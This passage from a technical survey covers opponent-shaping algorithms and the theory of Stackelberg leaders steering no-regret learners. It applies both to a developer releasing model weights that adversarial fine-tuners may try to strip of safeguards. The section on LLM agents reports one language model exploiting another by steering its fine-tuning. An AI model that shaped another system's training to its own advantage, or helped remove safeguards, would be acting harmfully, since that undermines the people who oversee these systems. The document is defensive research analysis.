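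Their repair, Stable Opponent Shaping or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. The number shrinks when the shaping term strongly opposes the LookAhead direction and when the players are close to a point where the slope is zero for both. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable point of this kind if it starts near one and takes small enough steps. SOS also did as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. However, Hutter found that LOLA exploits SOS when the two methods play the tandem game against each other. Choosing a method is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma, because two owners would both be better off if both chose SOS for their programs, but each does better individually with LOLA.

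One suspected cause of the arrogance was that each LOLA player models its opponent as naive, which is false when both use LOLA. A player could instead model the opponent as a LOLA player, who in turn models a LOLA player, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that the predicted steps do not always converge as levels are added. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each level. The COLA method avoids the regress by training two neural networks to output updates that are each correct given the other. It converged at a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA, but it did not remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that players with correct models of each other can still leave the tandem game's good resting points, so a false model of the opponent cannot be the whole explanation.

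LOLA is also sensitive to how a strategy is represented. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took two neural networks with different weights that played the prisoner's dilemma identically. After a single LOLA update, the two played very differently. LOLA also often ended in constant defection when the strategies were neural networks instead of tables of five probabilities. Their method, POLA, chooses the new strategy that does best after the opponent's update, minus a penalty for how much the player's behavior changes. Because this calculation depends only on behavior, players who behave identically before the update also behave identically after it, whatever their weights, as long as the best choice is unique. Finding the exact choice is usually too hard, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many gradient steps.

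### The opponent's learning run as one long game

LOLA looks ahead by one step of the opponent's learning, but an opponent may learn over hundreds of steps. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) address this by treating the opponent's whole learning run as a single game. Each move in this long game is the choice of a strategy for the next episode of the ordinary game. Their method, M-FOS, chooses a strategy, the players play the episode, the opponent updates its parameters, and M-FOS chooses again. In the simple games, a run lasted 100 updates. Ordinary trial-and-error training adjusts M-FOS to maximize its total payoff over the run. This training doesn't require derivatives of the opponent's update or knowledge of its learning rule, although in the simple games M-FOS was given the opponent's current strategy.

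Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS with M-MAML, a method that fits a model release better. M-MAML chooses only its starting parameters, taking into account how both players will learn from there, and then learns like a naive learner. The table gives the player's average payoff against a naive learner, followed by the naive learner's average payoff. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. In chicken, if one player drives straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100.

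| Player's method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −1.98 / −1.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| LOLA | −1.30 / −1.52 | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.94 / −0.97 |
| M-MAML (chooses only its start) | −1.25 / −1.28 | 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.27 / −0.27 |
| M-FOS (chooses throughout) | −0.51 / −2.14 | 0.20 / −0.20 | 0.97 / −1.03 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-MAML learned to start close to tit-for-tat, and both players then did much better than two naive learners. In chicken, its learned starting point gained about a quarter of what M-FOS gained. In matching pennies, where one player's gain equals the other's loss, it gained almost nothing.

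M-FOS did well against naive learners because it could keep changing its strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, it played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to get the learner to cooperate again. The learner scored below −2, less than it would have got by always defecting.

M-FOS also exploited a stronger opponent, one that saw M-FOS's next strategy in advance and calculated the best response to it. This is close to a Stackelberg game, and M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation. Its strategy resembles extortion in game theory, where a player follows a fixed rule for responding to the opponent's moves that makes cooperation the opponent's best choice but gives the extortionist most of the gains. A leader can therefore benefit from commitment even when the follower responds perfectly,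 at least if the leader's rule remains in force while the follower plays.

The results against LOLA are less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two different optimizers and reported the better result for each matchup. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS beat LOLA −0.73 to −2.09 when trained with a genetic algorithm, but the two were almost equal, at −1.03 and −1.02, when it was trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. In chicken, M-FOS initially lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87. It had started from a random strategy, and after a single update LOLA was usually driving straight. When M-FOS could also learn its opening strategy, it won 0.5 to −1.5. Two LOLA players averaged −85.96 against each other in chicken because both kept driving straight.

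### More players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended shaping to four kinds of game with three to five players. It compared LOLA with SHAPER, a simplified relative of M-FOS. A single SHAPER among naive learners usually raised the group's total payoff more than a single LOLA player did, but the advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew. SHAPER had the most trouble in games where cooperation is worthwhile only if a majority cooperates, such as a hunt that needs more than half the group. Adding more SHAPERs helped in a game where a single cooperator was enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs and fell when SHAPERs became a majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

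More recent methods avoid LOLA's expensive derivatives and can handle larger groups. LOQA works through the opponent's estimates of how much each action will earn. Advantage Alignment goes further and needs only a change to the quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning already uses, the advantage $A_t^i$, which measures how much better player $i$'s situation became at time $t$ than it expected. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the modified version as

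$$A_t^{*,i} = A_t^i + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^i \Big) A_t^j$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts over time and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If things have recently gone well for player $i$, the inner sum is positive and the player learns to favor actions that benefit the others. If things have gone badly, the sum is negative and the player learns to favor actions that hurt the others. This is similar to tit-for-tat, but it works in games that have no explicit action for cooperating.

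Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies and investors decide how much to spend on limiting climate damage. It kept total wealth high, while agents trained by an ordinary method to maximize everyone's summed rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. But all the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors another, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can shape unfamiliar agents. Duque and colleagues attribute part of the success to errors in the agents' value estimates, which temporarily biased them towards cooperation early in training.

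### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, and chose each move by writing a single letter. They learned through LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that many followers use. The opponent updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt contained a running count of all outcomes so far in those five episodes, so it could see how the opponent's play changed as the opponent learned.

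In this version of chicken, a player who drives straight gets 3 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if both drive straight they lose 5 each. Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each, because every training run ended with one driving straight and the other swerving, and the roles varied between runs. When one player was a shaper, it averaged 2.98 and its opponent averaged 1.01. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, the shaper raised both players' averages from 1.30 to 3.96.

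The shaper had more information than its opponent, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether this alone explained its success. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes that restarted with every episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but the players' habits at the start of training already favored that result. Changing the letters that stood for the opponent's moves changed the opponent's initial habits, and the better-informed player ended up with 1.00 against 3.00. A shaper still did well against an opponent with these new letters. In further tests, shapers averaged between 2.95 and 3.00 in chicken against opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

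These tests used one small model and games with two possible moves, and the researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of opponent. The results show that one language model can steer what another learns through fine-tuning if it can practice against that opponent first and supplies half of the experience the opponent trains on.

### What a developer can use

A developer knows exactly which weights the follower starts from, whereas many shapers have to infer their opponent's parameters. The coin-game players did worse when they had to do so. But the developer doesn't know the follower's data, loss or training settings, so LOLA's dependence on the opponent's learning rule remains a serious problem.

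Moving first also removes some of LOLA's faults. Letcher and colleagues point out that when both players update at the same time, LOLA assumes the opponent's next step depends on parameters the opponent cannot yet see. A follower who downloads a model starts from the developer's final weights, so here the assumption is correct. The developer has also finished learning by then, so there is no endless regress of mutual prediction and no "arrogance" from two players trying to shape each other. A single developer facing followers therefore mostly doesn't need the repairs in SOS and COLA.

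The distinction between anticipating and shaping carries over almost exactly. After one step of the follower's training, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, the gradient of the developer's payoff $J(\theta_1)$ with respect to the released weights is

$$\underbrace{\nabla J(\theta_1)}_{\text{anticipate}} - \underbrace{\eta H_0 \nabla J(\theta_1)}_{\text{shape}}$$

where $H_0$ is the Hessian of the follower's loss at $\theta_0$. The shortcut that treats the follower's steps as constants drops the shaping term, just as LookAhead does. In the prisoner's dilemma, where interests partly conflict, dropping the term cost the players nearly all their cooperation. Good results from the shortcut where leader and follower want the same thing are therefore weak evidence that it will work against adversarial followers.

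The formula also shows that a developer's influence is much narrower than a LOLA shaper's. LOLA's shaping term contains $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, the effect of the shaper's play on the opponent's incentives. If the opponent's payoff did not depend on the shaper's play, this matrix would be zero and LOLA would have nothing to shape. A developer has no such effect on the follower's loss. It only sets the starting point, so it cannot reward or punish each update as M-FOS does. Nor could it punish a follower much by changing the quality of next year's release, because the old weights remain available.

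Tit-for-tat suggests one way around this. It is a fixed rule, yet it responds to whatever the opponent does, and M-MAML did well by starting near it. Released weights also determine in advance how the model will change under any given training. A model that lost its general abilities when someone trained it on harmful data would have a form of retaliation built in. But the analogy fails in an important way, because a player facing tit-for-tat or extortion cannot edit the rule it is playing against, while a follower can retrain every weight that stores the developer's rule.

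Zhao and colleagues wanted POLA to stop identical behavior from leading to different updates. A developer needs those differences, because it wants a model that behaves normally at release but responds unusually to harmful training. Ordinary gradient descent makes such differences possible because its updates depend on the weights as well as the behavior. A follower whose updates depended only on behavior, as ideal POLA updates do, would get the same result from any two models that behave alike.

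M-MAML is the best available guide to what a starting point can achieve by itself, and its results suggest that this depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Releasing to a benign follower resembles a stag hunt, since the follower shares many of the developer's interests, while releasing to an adversarial one is closer to matching pennies, where choosing the start was worth 0.01. M-MAML also did badly against an opponent that planned over the whole run, getting −1.86 in the prisoner's dilemma while M-FOS got −0.67. Even these results may overstate what a developer could achieve, because M-MAML kept learning after its first move and maximized its payoff over the whole run, including the early rounds, when a starting point has the most influence.

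The starting point has more influence on the result when learning can end in several stable outcomes. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' control experiment with the game of chicken, changing the initial habits of two ordinary learners was enough to reverse who won. Released weights could have similar influence over fine-tuning if the loss has several basins. But those learners had no reason to leave a stable outcome once they reached it, whereas an adversarial fine-tuner can start another run with different settings.

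In one respect, the developer's problem is harder than the one in the experiments with more players. In one of the games Souly and colleagues used, the group succeeded if three of its five players cooperated. A developer needs every capable adversarial follower to fail or give up, because one who succeeds can supply the others.

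## How much a leader can gain from a follower that learns

The opponent-shaping experiments measured what particular programs earned against particular learners. Game theorists have proved limits that apply to whole classes of learners, and these help separate what a leader gains by committing from what it gains by changing its play later. In their setting, a leader and a follower play the same game for $T$ rounds. The leader knows both players' payoffs, though a developer often does not know them. The follower has a finite list of actions and learns from earlier rounds which to choose. For a model release, the follower's actions are ways of modifying the model, and each round is one attempt.

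### Regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

Suppose the leader plays $a_t$ in round $t$, the follower plays $b_t$, and the follower's payoff is $u_F(a_t,b_t)$. The follower's regret is the amount it would have gained by playing its best single action in every round:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_F(a_t,b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_F(a_t,b_t)$$

A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a total regret of 1,000 after a million rounds is an average of 0.001 per round. The regret formula holds the leader's moves fixed, although a leader who reacts to the follower might have played differently against a different follower.

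A follower's swap regret is the most it could have gained, in hindsight, from a rule that replaces every use of one action with another, for example every Left with Right and every Right with Mid. Low swap regret is a stronger requirement than low regret, because these rules include replacing every action with the same one, which is the only kind of change that ordinary regret covers.

A mean-based learner nearly always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines such a learner as one that, for some small number $\gamma$, plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's. Multiplicative weights, a common example, plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is that action's total and $\eta$ is the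 learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, an action that is 50 points behind the best one is about 150 times less likely to be played. Multiplicative weights is also no-regret, but it can have high swap regret.

### What a leader can secure

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can earn close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. It only has to repeat its Stackelberg commitment, adjusted slightly so that the follower has a clear best response. A small game from Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) illustrates this. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

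| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom always gives the leader at least as high a payoff as Top. A leader who cannot commit therefore plays Bottom, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom, both replies are equally good for the follower. When the follower plays Left, the leader averages 1.5, its Stackelberg value.

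The leader can avoid depending on a tie by playing Top 51% of the time. It then averages 1.47 when the follower plays Left, and each round in which the follower plays Right adds 0.02 to the follower's regret on average. A follower whose total regret is 1,000 after a million rounds can have played Right in only about 50,000 of them, or 5%. The general proof follows the same steps but assumes that the follower has no redundant actions. An action is redundant if some mixture of the follower's other actions always does at least as well, and the leader might be unable to make the follower strictly prefer such an action.

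A larger adjustment lowers the leader's payoff more in every round, while a smaller one reduces the follower's loss from each mistake and so allows more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show that if the follower's regret can be as large as $\sqrt{T}$, a leader who repeats one fixed mixture may fall short of the Stackelberg value by order $T^{3/4}$ in total. The shortfall per round is then of order $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

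### When the leader can get no more

In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The leader's moves over the whole game average out to some mixture, and a no-regret follower does about as well as the best fixed reply to that mixture. The leader therefore earns no more than if it had announced the mixture in advance. The most it can guarantee by announcing a mixture is its minimax payoff, which here equals its Stackelberg value.

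Deng and colleagues prove that a no-swap-regret learner limits the leader to the Stackelberg value in every game. For each action $b$ the follower played, we can average the leader's moves over the rounds in which it played $b$. If $b$ is a best response to this average, the leader could have got the same payoff by committing to the average, so it got at most the Stackelberg value in those rounds. If $b$ is not a best response, the follower would have gained by swapping it for a better action. A follower with little swap regret cannot have made that mistake in many rounds.

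The limit also applies to any no-regret learner with two actions. Such a follower could have changed its past play in three ways: always using one action, always using the other, or swapping the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the two fixed choices, so low regret implies low swap regret.

These limits can take a long time to matter. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a game, defined by a small number $\varepsilon$, with a Stackelberg value of 0. In this game, a leader can earn $r/\varepsilon$ per round from a follower whose average swap regret is $r$, as long as $r \le \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a leader can earn 0.5 per round from a follower whose average swap regret is only 0.0005.

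A follower with a limited budget may not be able to keep its regret low. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that such a follower has to decide whether to spend now or save for later without knowing what the leader will do. An adversarial follower who has to divide one attack budget among several releases faces a similar choice. The paper constructs a learner that resists manipulation despite a budget, but this requires a different guarantee from low swap regret.

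### Earning more by changing course

With three actions, a no-regret learner can be exploited. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where 0.01 stands for a small payoff that they shrink as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader profits only when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Mid and the leader gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the follower does.

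Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The follower always plays the action that would have earned it the most in total so far. After 500 rounds the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right, so the follower has been playing Left, and the leader has earned about zero. Once the leader switches, Left loses a point per round and falls behind Right after about five rounds. Mid gains a point per round but needs the whole second half to recover from −500. The follower therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the leader earns 2 per round during that time, or about 1 per round over the whole game.

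The follower ends with a total payoff of about 0. Playing Right or Mid in every round would also have earned 0, and playing Left would have lost 495, so the follower has no regret. However, it played Right only while the leader was playing Bottom, and Mid would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so its swap regret is about 495.

Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every mean-based learner, but the leader must know when the game ends, because Mid's total would overtake Right's if the leader kept playing Bottom. More generally, they describe the leader's task as steering a point whose coordinates are the totals of the follower's actions. The point's position determines what the follower plays, and each of the leader's moves pushes the point in some direction. The leader needs to change direction only where the follower is about to switch actions. Deng and colleagues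 left open how to compute the best path.

### Several followers

A leader with more than one follower may not be guaranteed even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two followers each choose one of two actions and get 1 if they coordinate and 0 otherwise. The leader has only one possible move, and it gets 1 if the followers coordinate on one pair of actions and 0 if they coordinate on the other. Its Stackelberg value is 1 if we assume that the followers settle on the outcome it prefers. But two no-regret learners who start on the other pair have no reason to leave it, so the leader gets 0 in every round.

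A leader that assumes its followers will settle on the worst equilibrium for it can still get less than it planned for. In a second example, every equilibrium between the followers gives the leader 0, but two no-regret learners can cycle through three outcomes that give it 0, 0 and −1, an average of −1/3. The followers' actions are correlated, so neither follower could gain by replacing one of its actions with the other, which makes the pattern a correlated equilibrium. D'Andrea proves that if the followers keep a version of swap regret low, a leader can secure the payoff it would get from the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it, which is −1/3 in this example.

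Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that when there are several followers, a leader may profit from changing its play over time even if each follower has no swap regret. They construct algorithms that protect the followers as a group, but these compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every round. They also prove that no efficient algorithms can both protect the group and keep regret low unless PPAD ⊆ FBPP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can find Nash equilibria efficiently.

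People who fine-tune the same model separately mostly do not affect each other's payoffs, so the developer plays a separate game with each follower and the two-player results apply. This changes when one follower's work affects another's payoff, for example when someone publishes a model without safeguards and others no longer need to make their own.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

The best single commitment against one known follower is easy to compute if the game is small enough to write down. For each possible reply, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture of moves among those that make that reply the follower's best response. The leader then picks the mixture with the highest payoff. According to *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the problem becomes NP-hard when the leader does not know which type of follower it faces, or when there are three players.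 Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm.

Planning a sequence of moves against a learner is computationally hard even with one follower and known payoffs. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff against a multiplicative-weights learner is within a fixed amount per round of the best plan's. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend the result to a broad class of mean-based learners under the same assumption. Their result holds even if the leader may randomize in every round.

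Their proof builds a game around the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected. To earn anything from a point, the leader must first spend rounds making one of the follower's actions attractive, and then collects a reward while the follower plays it. If the leader has prepared two connected points, a different action becomes more attractive to the follower and the rewards stop. A plan that earned nearly as much as possible would therefore identify a large unconnected set.

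The leader's problem is much easier in zero-sum games, where the payoffs add up to zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the leader plays its best reply to the follower's current mixture in each round, its total falls short of the best plan's by no more than the follower's regret. The bound is useful only if the follower's regret is low. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that, even in zero-sum games, the best plan is NP-hard to approximate if the follower always plays whatever would have done best so far, a method that does not guarantee low regret.

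*Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) studies rank-1 games, which are one step more general than zero-sum games. Efficient algorithms can find Nash equilibria in rank-1 games, but planning against a follower that learns by a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is still hard unless P = NP. This is true even if the leader has to choose one mixed strategy and keep it. The fixed-strategy case is closer to a release of model weights, because the leader commits once and its payoff depends on how the follower learns.

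None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with $n$ yes-or-no variables, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method. Assos and colleagues had suggested that the hypothesis might help to prove hardness for even smaller games, but it can no longer be used for that. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The refutation also doesn't help a leader in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

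The hardness results describe the worst case. In the games that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct, the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and Assos and colleagues list easier cases, such as games with two actions per player and followers with short memories. A developer who makes one release has a different difficulty, which is that it must choose among all possible settings of billions of weights. It can't work out every follower's reply to each one, as it could with ten candidate models and a short list of followers, so it has to search by gradient steps without any guarantee of finding the best release.

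### One release or several

A developer who publishes weights once cannot change them partway through the game. If a follower keeps trying ways to modify the same model and uses a no-regret learning rule, nearly all of its attempts end up close to its best response. The developer's average payoff then approaches what it would get against a follower who found the best response immediately.

Until the follower learns its best reply, its mistakes can benefit the developer. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call this gain passive surplus and describe it for zero-sum games in which the leader repeats its minimax strategy. Suppose a follower uses multiplicative weights and has two replies, one of which loses it a point each time. The leader's surplus adds up to about $(\ln 2)/\eta$, or 69 points with a learning rate of 0.01. The total is the same after ten thousand attempts as after a million. A defense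 that wastes attackers' time can be worth having, but in this model the developer's benefit stops growing once the attackers have learned.

Against a purely adversarial follower, the game is close to constant-sum, because the harm the developer wants to prevent is what the follower wants to achieve. If the two payoffs add up to a constant to within $\varepsilon$, the proof for constant-sum games still shows that the developer can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ per round above its minimax payoff. Foresight can help the developer find its minimax move, but adds little beyond that. To gain more, the developer needs an outcome that both sides prefer to a successful attack. The cost of an attack can create such an outcome, because it hurts the attacker without helping the developer. In the earlier example with a hardened model, the developer earned 7 because the attack cost more than it was worth,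 so the attacker stayed away.

The Stackelberg value in these theorems is also too generous a benchmark for open weights. As Mansour, Mohri and colleagues note in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), it allows the leader to commit to a mixture. Someone who downloads a model sees the actual weights and not just the odds. In the game with a value of 1.5, a follower who sees Top plays Left and the leader gets 0, while a follower who sees Bottom plays Right and the leader gets 1. A coin toss now averages 0.5, so the leader does better by choosing Bottom outright. In general, if $x$ is a release drawn at random and $BR(x)$ is the follower's best response to it,

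$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[u_L(x, BR(x))\big] \le \max_x u_L(x, BR(x))$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Randomizing over defenses therefore never beats publishing the best single one. The provider of a closed model can still benefit from a mixture, since it can draw a new defense for each request without revealing the choice.

A developer who publishes new models regularly can change its play. In the three-action game, ten rounds are enough to exploit a follower who plays the action with the highest running total. If this follower begins with Left, and the leader switches from Top to Bottom after five rounds, the leader earns nothing for six rounds and then 2 in each of the last four, an average of 0.8. People who reuse the tools and settings that worked on earlier models behave somewhat like this follower. But a follower who studies the new weights responds to them instead of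 to a running total, so the developer can't exploit old habits. Followers can also keep modifying the earlier models.

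## What happens when the leader's model of the follower is wrong

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, but a developer has to guess the payoffs of fine-tuners it will never meet. It can be wrong about what they want, about how they train and how much they can spend, or about what they can do at all. A leader can protect itself against some of these errors much better than others.

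### Two followers who look the same

A leader can fail even if it has narrowed the follower's goals to two possibilities. The proof in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* rescales the game from the previous section with a Stackelberg value of 1.5 and adds a second possible follower. The flexible follower wants to play Left when the leader plays Top and Right when the leader plays Bottom. The stubborn follower does better with Right whatever the leader plays.

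| Leader's move | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff | Flexible follower's payoff | Stubborn follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bottom | Left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the stubborn follower, the leader should always play Bottom, which earns it 1 per round. Against the flexible one, it should play Top slightly more than half the time, which earns it nearly 1.5.

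Suppose the follower plays Right in every round. To do well against the stubborn follower, the leader must play Bottom in almost every round. But Right is also the flexible follower's best reply to Bottom, so a flexible follower can keep playing Right without regret, and the leader never finds out which follower it faces. If the follower is flexible, the leader loses 0.5 per round for as long as the game lasts.

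Testing the follower with a few rounds of Top doesn't help, because a flexible follower can ignore them and lose almost nothing. If the leader plays Top often enough, a flexible no-regret follower eventually has to respond, but playing Top that often loses the leader a lot if the follower is stubborn. A leader that plays Top 51% of the time from the start earns only 0.49 per round against the stubborn follower. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any method the leader uses, some no-regret follower makes it lose a constant amount per round in one of the two cases. The leader's only problem is not knowing the payoffs, since a leader that knew them could get close to the Stackelberg value against either follower.

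The flexible follower also has a motive to look stubborn. It gets 1 per round if the leader keeps playing Bottom, but only about 0.5 if the leader steers it. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) describes the general result that a follower who fakes its payoffs can bring about almost any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee whatever the follower does. In this game the maximin payoff is 1, which is what the deceived leader gets.

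### What the leader would have to observe

To steer the follower, a leader needs to know which reply the follower prefers to each mixture of the leader's moves, but not the follower's exact payoffs. Doubling all those payoffs, for example, wouldn't change which replies the follower prefers. With an approximate estimate, the leader can choose a mixture slightly inside the region where the follower gives the reply the leader wants. Zhang and colleagues prove that the leader's average payoff then approaches the Stackelberg value, provided that the estimate becomes accurate enough and that making it takes up a vanishing share of the rounds.

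To get such an estimate, the leader needs to know something about how the follower learns. In games with two actions each, the leader only needs to know that the follower always shifts towards the action that would have done better against the leader's last move. Each round, the leader plays a mixture, watches which way the follower shifts, and halves the range that must contain the switching point, so ten rounds locate it to within a thousandth. In larger games, the leader can work out the payoffs from the size of the follower's shifts if it knows the follower's update rule and step sizes.

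Even a leader who knows the follower's rule may learn the payoffs very slowly. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) studies a follower who always plays the best reply to the average of the leader's past moves. The leader looks for a commitment that no small change would improve by much. In the worst case, finding one takes at least $e^{C/\varepsilon}$ rounds, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the leader wants and $C$ is a constant. In the proof, the leader must pass through a chain of regions, each of which points only to the next. Because the follower responds to the whole history, each shift of the average takes longer than the one before.

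Followers that are easy to exploit when their payoffs are known can also be hard to learn about. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that in some games, a leader can find its Stackelberg strategy reasonably quickly against no-swap-regret followers but needs exponentially many rounds against mean-based followers.

A developer that releases a model once cannot run any of these experiments on future followers. It can study what people did to earlier models, or simulate an attacker as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but either way it has to assume that future followers will behave similarly.

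### Planning for near-best replies

A leader that cannot remove its uncertainty can leave a margin for error. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, consider a follower who may choose any reply whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best:

$$BR_\delta(x) = \Big\{\, y : u_F(x,y) > \max_{y'} u_F(x,y') - \delta \,\Big\}$$

The leader assumes that the follower will pick whichever of these replies is worst for the leader, and chooses its move accordingly:

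$$V_\delta = \max_x \min_{y \in BR_\delta(x)} u_L(x,y)$$

The resulting pair of moves is a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The definition applies whether the follower's reply differs from the predicted one because the leader misjudged the payoffs or because the follower failed to find its best reply. It also covers a follower that learns slowly. According to *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), a leader facing a no-regret learner can secure what it would get from a follower whose payoff falls short of the best reply's by the learner's average regret per round.

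Take the flexible follower again, and let the leader play Top with probability $p$. The follower gets $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so Left is better by $2p-1$. To rule out Right, the leader has to increase this advantage to $\delta$. It therefore plays Top with probability $(1+\delta)/2$ and earns

$$3(1-p) = 1.5(1-\delta)$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the leader plays Top 55% of the time and earns 1.35. At $\delta = 1/3$, its payoff falls to 1, which it could get by always playing Bottom. For any larger $\delta$, it should always play Bottom and stop trying to steer the follower.

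A small margin does not protect this leader against the stubborn follower, who always plays Right. If the leader plays Top 55% of the time, it earns 0.45, less than half of what it would have earned by always playing Bottom. A leader that planned for a $\delta$ above 1/3 would have been safe, but only because it had given up the extra profit from the flexible follower.

How much a margin costs depends on the inducibility gap, $\Delta$. For each of the follower's actions, the leader can look for the mixture that makes this action better than all others by the widest margin. The inducibility gap is the smallest of these margins. In the example it is 1, because Top makes Left better by 1 and Bottom makes Right better by 1. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues prove that

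$$V_\delta \ge V_{\text{strong}} - \frac{\delta}{\Delta} \quad \text{for } 0 < \delta < \Delta$$

The proof starts from the leader's ordinary Stackelberg commitment and mixes in the strategy that most strongly favors the desired reply. If this second strategy gets a weight of $\delta/\Delta$, the desired reply beats every other by at least $\delta$, and the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$. A margin $\delta$ of 0.01 lowers the leader's payoff by at most 0.02 when the gap $\Delta$ is 0.5, but could lower it by 0.5 when the gap is 0.02.

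When $\delta$ is larger than the gap, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly. Gan and colleagues give an example with five moves for each player and a gap that can be as small as we like. If the gap is 0.01, the leader can secure a payoff of 1 as long as $\delta$ is no larger than 0.01. The payoff falls to 0.8 when $\delta$ is just above 0.01, and to 0.2 once $\delta$ exceeds 0.04. In general, when $\delta$ exceeds the gap, the leader is guaranteed only its maximin payoff.

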